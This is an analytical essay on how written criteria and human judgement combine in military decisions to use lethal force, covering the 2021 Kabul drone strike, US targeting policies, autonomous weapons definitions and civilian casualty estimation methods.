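# Explicit Criteria and Human Judgement in Decisions to Use Lethal Force

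## What a decision to use lethal force consists of

In most strikes, armed forces use both explicit criteria and human judgement to decide whom and what to attack. Explicit criteria are conditions written down before the event, specific enough that two people or a computer program could check whether a case meets them. A list of hospitals that pilots may not bomb is an example. Judgement is a decision that an authorised person makes by weighing the case at hand when the written conditions leave the answer open. For example, an officer may have to decide whether a man loading a car is preparing an attack. How much of the decision written criteria can settle matters more now that software proposes targets to commanders and some weapons pick their own targets once a person has switched them on.

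### One strike from detection to review

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, which ran the operation, gave a timed account of the day at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then carried out his own investigation.

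The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a target that emerges too late for normal planning into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. The steps can overlap, and a crew that finds a target with its own armed drone may run through several of them almost at once. (The Air Force revised the publication on 1 May 2026 and, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), added requirements on reducing civilian harm.)

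Finding a target starts from a description of what to look for. Three days before the strike, an attack at the airport gate had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. In the 36 hours before the strike, more than 60 intelligence reports warned of further attacks by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, and other intelligence pointed to a particular compound. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at that compound. Two observers could have checked that the car and the place matched the intelligence, and agreed. But Corollas were common in the city, so someone had to judge whether the match meant anything.

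Fixing and tracking the target meant working out who was in the car and what they intended. The doctrine distinguishes three levels of identification: friend, foe or neutral; the type of vehicle or platform; and, when possible, intent. A sensor can often establish the type, but intent has to be inferred. Watchers used as many as six Reaper drones to observe the car for about eight hours while men carried bags and jugs in and out of it. In the afternoon, they took the items being loaded into the boot for explosives. One of the car's stops was the office of Ahmadi's employer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said concluded that confirmation bias had crept in because the attackers at the airport had used a computer bag, which made the handover of a computer bag look sinister. The evidence had to support "reasonable certainty" of an imminent threat, a standard with no numerical threshold.

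In the step the doctrine calls "target", staff check the proposed attack against the no-strike list, the restricted target list, the rules of engagement (a state's orders to its forces on when, where and against whom they may use force) and the law of war. They also estimate the harm to bystanders. Looking up a building on a list is about as close as warfare gets to applying a purely explicit criterion, while counting the people near a parked car through a drone's camera relies much more on judgement. The strike cell, a team in Qatar, saw two adult men and believed the area was clear of civilians. It waited until the car was stationary and chose a single Hellfire missile with a fuse set to detonate inside the vehicle. Said later found that careful study of the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before launch.

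Approving an attack depends partly on written orders and partly on judgement. Orders specify in advance who holds engagement authority, the power to approve an attack. Here the commander of the strike cell held it, but no order specified whether he should use it that afternoon, so he had to judge. McKenzie described a case that built up over the day from the intelligence, the car's movements and finally its position about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come. The doctrine also lets a headquarters pass engagement authority down to an aircrew, who must then check that criteria chosen by another officer's judgement are met before releasing a weapon.

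The missile hit at 4:53 p.m. Military analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead, according to investigation files that the New York Times obtained and Common Dreams quoted. Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike and admitted the mistake on 17 September. The official *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) states that the car posed no risk to US forces and that the assessment of who was in the target area was inaccurate.

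McKenzie held that the strike followed the rules of engagement, and Said found no violation of law. If they were right, the failure lay in the facts to which people applied the rules. A rule that permits attacks only on imminent threats does not protect people who are wrongly judged to be threats, and in Kabul that judgement rested on hours of interpretation. Said concluded that the process broke down when analysts linked the intelligence to a specific house and car.

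### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. "Do not fire within 500 metres of a listed hospital" is a rule, because anyone with the list, a map and the target's coordinates gets the same answer. "Do not cause excessive harm" is a standard, since the person applying it has to decide what counts as excessive.

In his 1992 article *Rules versus Standards*, the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour decides in advance how fast is too fast, while one that forbids "excessive speed" leaves that decision to drivers and afterwards to courts. Rules therefore take more work to write, because someone has to study the problem before any case arises, but less to apply, because nobody has to study it again. The extra drafting is worthwhile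 when the same situation comes up thousands of times, but when situations are rare and unlike one another, much of it goes into cases that never happen.

Rules also produce wrong results in edge cases. The 500-metre rule forbids using a small, precise weapon against a mortar crew 450 metres from a hospital, even where the blast would reach nobody else, but allows a very large bomb at 510 metres. It also does not protect a clinic that opened last week and is not yet on the list. Kaplow attributed such errors more to simplicity than to the form of a rule. A drafter could make the distance depend on the size of the weapon and add exceptions. The rule would then err less often, but it would take more work to draft and to train people to use.

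His analysis was about law in general, and the trade-offs are different in targeting. A court may have months to apply a standard, whereas an officer may have minutes and a blurred picture. A computer applies a complicated rule nearly as fast as a simple one, which removes one of the old reasons for keeping rules short. But it doesn't reduce the work of deciding beforehand what the rule should contain, and if the rule gives the wrong result in a borderline case, a program will repeat the error every time that case comes up.

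### Three duties in the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on anyone planning or carrying out an attack. Their best-known written form is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, though it accepts versions of all three duties.

Distinction is the duty, set out in Articles 48, 51 and 52, to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one.

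The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The Protocol doesn't specify a ratio between the two or a unit for measuring either. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

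Under the duty of precautions in Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

The words "feasible", "excessive" and "definite" set standards rather than rules. Armed forces turn parts of these duties into rules through no-strike lists, approval levels and orders to particular units, but the treaty text itself still requires judgement. The duties also depend on one another. The cell in Kabul expected no civilian deaths, so it had almost nothing to weigh under proportionality. A better method of weighing lives against military advantage would not have saved anyone in the courtyard, because the outcome depended on distinction and verification.

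### Autonomy and the human role

Humans made every decision in the Kabul strike. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once it is activated. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this the predominant view and finds variants of it at the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition covers some equipment that armed forces have used for decades.

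*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) explains that autonomous weapons work from target profiles. A profile is a set of indicators that the weapon's sensors and software can recognise, and the weapon uses force when something in its surroundings matches the profile. People therefore make the decision earlier than with other weapons, based on assumptions about later conditions, and they may not know the exact target, place or time. A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes or ranks targets or options for a person to approve.

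A human is in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and on the loop if a person supervises and can stop attacks that the machine begins. The two roles are harder to separate in practice. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. The entry counts the gun as fully autonomous even though a commander can switch it off, because it selects and engages targets by itself and because a person is much less able than the machine to follow events and react. A weapon can also change category when its settings change. Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of the C-RAM, a system against incoming rockets and shells, and argues that many existing weapons fit several of the official US definitions, depending on the mode in which they run. Diplomats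 at the United Nations have tried to avoid relying on these categories by using the phrase "meaningful human control", but its meaning is also disputed.

In 2026 the argument has moved to software that directs other weapons. Suppose a program combines the feeds from many sensors, picks out a vehicle, and sends a drone to destroy it at given coordinates. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, focuses on who chooses the target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* explains that the directive excludes munitions that attack a target a person has already designated. In this example the program chose the target, and no person designated it. A reviewer who examined the drone and the program separately could still miss the autonomous weapon, because the drone doesn't select its target and the program may not count as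 a weapon.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, proposes to close this gap by counting as an autonomous weapon any agent that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. That definition is sound, but the paper then adds that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall under the directive. This is much broader and would include planning tools whose every suggestion a person reviews. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing terms.

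The outcome matters in practice because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, called the Department of War by the US administration since September 2025) to revise the directive within 90 days. That same month, a Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, covered new US targeting doctrine that describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine was describing a possible future and the Pentagon was describing the present. But whether the reply is true of a given program depends on what counts as selecting a target.

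### Three separate questions

Arguments about machines and lethal force often treat three questions as one, although answering one does not settle the others. The questions are whether anyone can write the criteria, whether a machine can apply them, and who is accountable for the result.

An explicit criterion can be easy to write and still not be enough for a decision to use lethal force. A program could have applied the criterion "a white Corolla that has stopped at this compound", and it would have picked out Ahmadi's car. Other criteria are easy to state but hard for a machine to apply. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. Most soldiers can understand that rule, but a sensor may not be able to detect a surrender in smoke or at night. A machine may also apply something that is not an explicit criterion in the sense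 used here. For example, software trained on thousands of labelled images can sort vehicles into types although nobody has written down the conditions it uses.

According to Boulanin and colleagues, states and experts also disagree about whether the law of war requires human judgement. Some read it as regulating only effects, so a military may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Others read it as also requiring people to make certain evaluations themselves. A program that applied the criteria as well as a careful officer would be good enough under the first reading but might still be unlawful under the second.

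Human judgement does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. People made every decision in the Kabul strike, and investigators could reconstruct the day almost minute by minute. McKenzie told reporters that he was fully responsible for the strike. Three months later the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, endorsed his commanders' recommendation of no disciplinary action, as OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reported.

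Autonomous weapons make blame harder to assign because a machine has no criminal intent. *Warfare* points out that the person who chose to activate the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but concedes that it may seem unfair to blame that person for an unpredictable act. Boulanin and colleagues hold that lawful use requires being able to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to particular people, as well as to foresee and limit those effects.

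## Rules of engagement and strike policies

Armed forces use rules of engagement to turn law and policy into orders for particular troops. The rules must always comply with the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), but they may be stricter. For example, a commander can forbid a lawful attack because it would offend an ally or turn a town against his troops.

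A soldier works under several layers of instruction. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, two officers who taught law at the US Naval War College, describe a Marine platoon that chooses how to carry out its mission but must stay within the mission order, the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the law of war. They argue that an autonomous weapon operates within pre-set limits in much the same way. The comparison works better for a boundary on a map, which a programmer can enter as coordinates, than for commander's intent, which guides people when events depart from the plan.

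### Terms that soldiers have to apply

American rules allow force on two main grounds. Once the government has declared an armed group hostile, troops may attack its members whatever they are doing at the time. Against anyone else, troops need a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force against them or people they protect, or hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. Soldiers will usually agree on whether someone has shot at them, but they may disagree about whether a man digging beside a road at night is burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch. Air-defence crews can reduce intent to speed, height and heading, but soldiers have no such measurements for judging the man's intent.

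Positive identification means establishing, to the standard the rules set, that the proposed target is lawful. The standard is often "reasonable certainty", as it was in Kabul. Some orders also specify the evidence. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* summarises a leaked study of American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, which describes a requirement for two independent forms of intelligence that the person belonged to an approved terrorist organisation. Counting the forms of intelligence is simple, but an analyst still has to judge what each one shows.

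Target lists leave less to the judgement of the person who consults them, because the judgement goes into compiling the list. The no-strike list names places that forces may not attack, and the restricted target list names lawful targets that they may attack only on conditions set by a commander. For example, the commander may allow pilots to bomb a power station only with a weapon that spares the turbines, or only after a higher headquarters agrees.

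Commanders can delegate engagement authority or withhold it. A general may let a platoon leader fire in self-defence but require his own approval for planned attacks on buildings, or for strikes expected to kill more than a certain number of civilians. Withholding authority brings in a second opinion and often a lawyer. It also takes time, and a target in a moving car may be gone before the answer comes.

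### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive intended to reduce civilian deaths caused by his troops. International forces had killed 828 civilians the year before, according to War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*. The directive was classified, but the command released parts of it.

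Some of the directive's provisions were rules in Kaplow's sense. According to Fox News (2015), it banned troops from entering or firing on mosques and required Afghan forces to accompany them into homes. It also allowed self-defence when soldiers' lives were at risk. The provision on air strikes was a standard. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) quotes its instruction that commanders "must weigh the gain" of close air support, meaning air strikes to help troops in a fight, against civilian casualties. Two careful officers could apply this standard to the same house and reach opposite decisions. McChrystal acknowledged in the directive that restraint put his soldiers at risk, but he thought an alienated population was more dangerous.

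Felter and Shapiro's evidence for this comes from research that used the military's own incident records to track what happened after troops harmed civilians. In Iraq, the median incident led to about two extra insurgent attacks in an average district over the following two weeks. Coalition forces also received about 1.6 fewer tips from the public in the following week, measured by province. In April 2010, an advisory team within the NATO-led force found that attacks in Afghanistan stayed higher for 14 weeks after the force killed civilians. RFE/RL quoted Shapiro's estimate that avoiding ten average-sized incidents in Helmand province meant six fewer attacks and one less American casualty.

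These studies measure the effects of killing civilians, not of the directive. On Shapiro's Helmand figure, a restriction that prevents ten incidents increases American casualties overall if troops suffer more than one extra casualty while obeying it. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) cites Felter and Shapiro for the conclusion that McChrystal's policy saved civilians but increased US casualties. It is hard to say how much of either effect came from the directive, because McChrystal also asked for 40,000 more troops and changed the whole campaign's strategy.

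The case study *From Principle to Practice* found that the US military in Afghanistan made serious efforts to reduce the danger that air strikes posed to civilians only when its doctrine called for winning over the population. The study observed little immediate effect from pressure by humanitarian organisations. If that is right, the restrictions depended on a theory of how to win, and a commander with a different theory would have set different restrictions.

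### "Near certainty" outside war zones

The most detailed public American rules on killing cover strikes on terrorism suspects outside active war zones, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. President Barack Obama issued them in May 2013 as the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). Utah Public Radio (2016) reported that the government released them three years later under a court order won by the American Civil Liberties Union.

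To put a known individual forward for a lethal strike, officials had to show that the law allowed an attack on him and that he posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". When the operation took place, they also needed near certainty that he was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. They had to judge that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed.

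The guidance set no percentage for "near certainty" and told the agencies to agree on procedures for assessing it. "Imminent" is equally open to interpretation, since a threat that is also "continuing" need not be expected on a particular date. The test for bystanders depends on first judging who is a non-combatant. The guidance excluded from that category anyone who belonged to an enemy force, took a direct part in hostilities or was targetable in national self-defence. If analysts wrongly classify every man in a compound as a fighter, a strike that kills all of them still appears to meet the test.

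President Donald Trump replaced this text with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). In October 2022, President Joe Biden replaced Trump's policy with the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored his earlier policy, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

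| | 2013 (Obama) | 2017 (Trump, restored 2025) | 2022 (Biden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The named person poses a continuing, imminent threat to Americans | The group is fighting the United States or poses a continuing, imminent threat to it | The named person belongs to a group in an approved country plan and poses a continuing, imminent threat to Americans |
| Bystanders | Near certainty of no harm | Near certainty of no harm | Near certainty of no harm |
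| Capture | Not feasible | Generally preferred; the agency decides whether it is practical | Not feasible |
| Who approves | The President approves each plan; an agency head can approve a name if senior officials all agree and the President knows | The President approves action against a new group and in some other cases; otherwise senior officials from several agencies | The President approves each country plan and each name |
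| Exceptions | The President | The ordinary approval process; the President can also act outside the policy | The President, either in a country plan or case by case |
| Report due | 48 hours | 14 days after an operation or campaign ends | 48 hours, then a full report within seven days |

All three policies use the same words about bystanders and differ mainly in whether the threat test applies to the person or the group. Under the 2017 policy, officials no longer had to argue that a particular man threatened Americans if he belonged to a group that did, and their proposals did not have to separate named individuals from other targets. Biden's memorandum restored the test for each person.

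The 2017 and 2022 policies also did not cover force used to defend American or partner troops. US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, calls these defensive strikes. CBS News reported that the command typically authorises them itself, while deliberate strikes went through the Joint Staff and the executive branch under Biden. An officer who classifies a strike as defensive therefore affects who has to approve it.

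In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that loosened the process further. Officials told CBS News that it gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to target and widened the range of people they could strike. Hegseth replied "Correct" to the report on social media. This was a large change from the process in the leaked study, in which seven decision-makers, including the President, each had to approve a strike. Military leaders blamed White House involvement for slow responses to short-lived targets, according to an official cited in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). A senior defence official conceded to CBS News that the faster process raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. In ProPublica's *The US Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, current and former national security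 staff also describe a lower level of approval and broader categories of target.

### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the attacker chooses a target by a pattern of behaviour, without knowing who the person is. Raman and colleagues give the example of young men doing jumping jacks at what looks like a militant training camp. An analyst could write the pattern down as a checklist, and software could search video for it. But how likely it is that someone who matches the pattern is a fighter depends on who else behaves that way. In a district where nine out of ten men with rifles are farmers guarding their animals, the criterion "carries a rifle" will pick out a farmer nine times out of ten, however accurately the observer spots rifles.

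According to Raman and colleagues, the near certainty standard moved the burden of proof from such signatures to positive identification. The 2013 guidance did not end attacks on unidentified people, however. It had a separate section for "terrorist targets other than identified" individuals, which included explosives stores and vehicles carrying bombs, whose drivers might be unidentified. Under the 2022 memorandum, any strike on a target other than an approved, identified individual needed a variance from the President. The watchers in Kabul made the same kind of inference from signatures when they judged a car by its stops and its cargo.

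### Whether the tighter tests saved lives

The raw numbers from Pakistan appear to show that the standard Obama announced in May 2013 sharply reduced civilian deaths. Bennett-Jones, writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted between 416 and 953 civilians killed in the 371 strikes before the announcement, and between zero and six in the 42 strikes after it.

Raman and colleagues used the Bureau's data to test whether the policy caused the fall. They fitted one trend to monthly civilian deaths before a cutoff and another to those after it, then measured the gap between the two trends at the cutoff. They chose July 2011 as the cutoff because officials told them the government had applied the standard long before announcing it. The gap was about 12 deaths a month, or two per strike. Average civilian deaths fell from 11.9 a month before the cutoff to 1.7 after it, and combatants'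 average share of the dead rose from 69 to 95 per cent.

The estimate is less secure than those averages suggest. With the more cautious error calculation, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). When the authors widened the window to four years on each side, the estimate shrank to 8.5 deaths a month and missed the threshold by more (p = 0.144). They confirmed their cutoff by searching the same data for a break, which tends to exaggerate the gap at the chosen date, and they had no comparison country. Militants may have changed their behaviour, and the most dangerous were already dead, although the authors found no sudden change in the number of strikes or combatants killed.

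Most of the fall in civilian deaths came before Obama signed the document. By the paper's counts, 83 of the 90 civilian deaths after July 2011 came before May 2013, but the monthly toll in that period was already about 70 per cent lower than before July 2011. Closer scrutiny of each strike, which the document later made standard, is a more plausible cause than the written criteria themselves, and the authors also credit the process rather than the text.

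Lushenko argues in *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* that counterterrorism strikes involve no trade-off between protecting civilians and military necessity. The data do not fully support this claim, because strikes in Pakistan fell from about five a month to three, and the study did not measure what people did after the United States chose not to strike them. Lushenko accepts that there could be a trade-off in declared war zones, where troops under fire may need immediate air support.

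The American figures since 2025 are hard to use as a test of the looser rules. The Pentagon counted one civilian death from its operations in 2023, two in 2024 and 153 in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). All 153 died in three air strikes during a large bombing campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen, so the rise may be due more to the amount of bombing than to the approval rules. The monitoring group Airwars put the campaign's toll at at least 258.

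The Pentagon's count also leaves out about 120 people whom American forces killed in 2025 in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. The White House describes the targets as drug traffickers in designated terrorist organisations, while some legal experts regard them as civilians suspected of crimes. Knowing with more certainty who was on board would not settle that disagreement.

### Whether a policy can bind its author

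The President can waive all of these policies. The 2013 guidance applied its near certainty tests "absent extraordinary circumstances" and preserved his power to approve lawful strikes outside it. The 2017 policy recognized his "prerogative to authorize action inconsistent with this guidance". He can also change where a policy applies. The 2022 memorandum covered only places outside "areas of active hostilities", and the President decided which countries counted as such areas.

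Victims cannot enforce the policies either, because the 2013 and 2017 texts both state that they create no enforceable rights against the United States, and American courts have been unwilling to review the strikes. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over a drone strike in Yemen because it considered such strikes a matter for the elected branches. Raman and colleagues quote the lawyer Jameel Jaffer's complaint that the law Obama's officials invoked "was their own".

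The criteria are orders to the President's subordinates, but they do not bind the President as a court-enforced statute would. Under the 2022 memorandum, an agency head who wanted to strike an unidentified target had to explain in writing why the attack was lawful and necessary. Lawyers and officials from several departments then reviewed the request before the President decided. Under this procedure, whoever wants an exception to the default has to justify it, and there is a written record of who asked.

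The 2013 guidance also required a report within 48 hours on strikes that went ahead, explaining why officials believed the operation had met the criteria and what collateral damage it had done. Because the rules were written, a court could order their release, and outsiders could compare one President's criteria with the next one's. The White House also had to report the 2025 policy change to Congress.

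A record is of little use if the government denies the strike. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) discusses reports of renewed American drone strikes in Yemen despite official denials. Even when the government acknowledges a strike, someone has to find out who died, and CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* warns that civilian casualties from air strikes can be hard to recognise when they occur. The Pentagon has cut the staff who work on this. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had about 40 people in January 2025 and lost roughly two thirds of them that year (Department of War, *DoW 2025 CP CoE Annual Report*, 2026). Hegseth also replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose officers advise commanders on whether a strike is lawful.

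## Civilian casualty estimates, thresholds and the judgement of proportionality

Before a planned air or artillery strike, American military staff estimate how many bystanders it will hurt, using a written procedure with distances, tables and a formula. This puts a number on the expected civilian harm, which is one side of the proportionality test. The procedure doesn't quantify the other side, the military advantage, or specify how much harm would be excessive.

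### The American estimation method

The fullest public text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction CJCSI 3160.01B, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) outline of a five-day course for analysts cites a revised version from July 2024.

The method has five levels. At each one, an analyst draws a line around the target at a set distance and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If there are some, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, which shortens the distance by restricting the choice of weapon or the way it explodes.

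The distance is called the collateral effects radius. It combines how far the warhead's effects reach with how far the weapon might miss. The second part comes from two errors:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

The delivery error is the radius around the aimpoint in which 90 per cent of the weapons land. The location error is the radius that contains the target's true position 90 per cent of the time. If they are 3 and 4 metres, the total error is 5 metres. For the first three levels, the warhead's reach ends where a standing, unprotected person would have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If 50 people stood just beyond that line, where the chance was 8 per cent, the strike would seriously wound four of them on average, and the estimate could still be "low".

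Suppose that an armed group stores rockets in a disused workshop near a block of flats. (The real radii are on a classified network, so the figures in this example are invented.)

At Level 1, the analyst confirms that others have positively identified the workshop and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it, and checks whether civilians use the building. The analyst then applies the widest radius, which covers almost every conventional US weapon, and looks inside it for civilian objects, human shields, and sites such as chemical plants that could release poison. The flats are inside this radius, so the estimate is high. If the imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. The first version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), let commands use images up to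 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed.

Level 2 considers only guided weapons and has two radii, one for single warheads and one for cluster weapons. Level 3 uses the radius of a particular warhead and fuse. A bomb that explodes underground or inside a solid building throws fewer fragments, so its radius is shorter, but the flats are still within it.

Level 4 measures a different kind of harm. It assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is that the building collapses on them. The radius now ends where the blast would cause less than 1 per cent structural damage, and it depends on how the flats are built. Guided bombs must normally explode inside the target or below ground. If the flats are still too close, or if civilians are known to gather outdoors nearby, the analyst goes on to Level 5 and estimates casualties:

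casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The block has three floors of 100 by 50 feet, or 15,000 square feet in all, and about 40 per cent of that, or 6,000 square feet, is inside the line. The regional command's population table gives 4 people per 1,000 square feet of such housing at night and 1.5 by day. The casualty factor is 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half of the radius, and 1.0 if any part of it is in the inner half. With a factor of 0.25, the estimate is 6 casualties at night and 2.25 by day, which the analyst rounds up to 3. If the casualty threshold is 5, the estimate is low by day, and the analyst adds the restriction "Day attack only".

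If the aimpoint moves a few metres and one corner of the block falls within the inner half, the estimates rise to at least 24 at night and 9 by day, even though the real danger to the residents hardly changes.

Two analysts who enter the same figures will get the same answer, but some of those figures depend on their judgement. They estimate the affected share of a building in steps of 5 per cent, and decide whether a shack is uninhabitable and whether to measure from the nearest building or the weakest one. Commands can also replace the table's densities with their own, based on what they know about local habits. The resulting casualty estimate includes the injured as well as the dead.

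### What the method leaves out

The method doesn't count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It assumes that weapons work as designed. It also leaves out secondary explosions. In the example, it would ignore an explosion of the rockets in the workshop, although that could do more damage than the bomb. Tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft guns are exempt from the procedure.

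A footnote in the instruction reports that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, as happened in Kabul. The most elaborate written criteria in the process therefore address a smaller source of error.

The Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat the results of collateral damage estimation as ground truth or a precise casualty count. They add that the method should not be the only reason to delay fire on a lawful target, and that it doesn't limit self-defence. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' centre for joint doctrine, similarly presents the method as support for a decision "rather than a restrictive framework".

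### What a casualty threshold decides

The 2015 instruction calls the threshold the noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value, or NCV. If the casualty estimate exceeds this value by day, by night and during any special event, the strike needs approval from the defence secretary or the President, unless they have delegated that power. The army lawyer Adams (2017) describes the value as the maximum number of possible casualties within a given decision maker's authority.

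A threshold therefore usually determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. An attack below the threshold is still unlawful if the expected harm is excessive relative to what the attack would achieve, and an attack above it may be lawful if the target is important enough. The last of the method's five basic questions has separate parts for whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision must go to a higher level.

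Critics have called the use of casualty cut-off values a war crime in itself. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, replies that using one does not establish the state of mind that the International Criminal Court's statute requires for the crime. This is right about the value itself, since a rule about who must approve a strike does not show that anyone meant to attack civilians. But the argument does not protect an officer who approves a plainly excessive strike because the casualty estimate was under the limit.

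People disagree even about whom to count. The instruction's definition of noncombatants includes the wounded. Adams argues that wounded fighters are not noncombatants and that the law doesn't protect them from incidental harm. For a strike near a field hospital full of wounded fighters, an analyst who accepted his view would produce a lower estimate than one who followed the instruction.

### Thresholds in Iraq, Syria and Gaza

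The American thresholds were originally meant to make it easier to shoot, according to the account that Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, gave Defense Daily in 2021. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, walking to his car with four other people. Gersten's team took them for bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida objected that nobody could prove it, and Omar drove away. According to Gersten, Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on numbers in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six civilian casualties and an estimate of four could overrule such objections.

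The limit in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014, it was zero for most targets until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on who the target was. Gersten gave the examples of zero for a low-level commander and 30 for Osama bin Laden. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) described limits set for each command, which varied by region for political reasons.

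Under a limit of zero, an officer could still ask for a higher value to allow a strike that was expected to hurt civilians. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a value of 15, and said that Austin agreed every time and told him to do what he thought best. Requiring higher approval adds a delay and a record, but not much scrutiny if the superior always agrees. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that the coalition later moved the decision on strikes that might cause civilian casualties from the head of Central Command to the task force commander or his deputy.

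Investigators sometimes treated the number as a limit that a strike could break. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a military report on a strike that killed civilians at Hatra, Iraq. The report found that the strike had violated the standard of "NCV = 0".

The figures for Gaza come from journalists' interviews, not from published orders. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that, just after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk (summarised in Reuters, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*). According to Dawn, the military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in one day. Country News reports that the Times spoke to more than 100 soldiers and officials. It also reports that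 the military acknowledged changing its rules but said its forces had followed the law.

Earlier in 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 had published similar figures in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Two of its sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member marked by Lavender, a program that proposed targets. They said it had previously allowed none for low-ranking militants. According to the article, the army had also approved more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander on several occasions.

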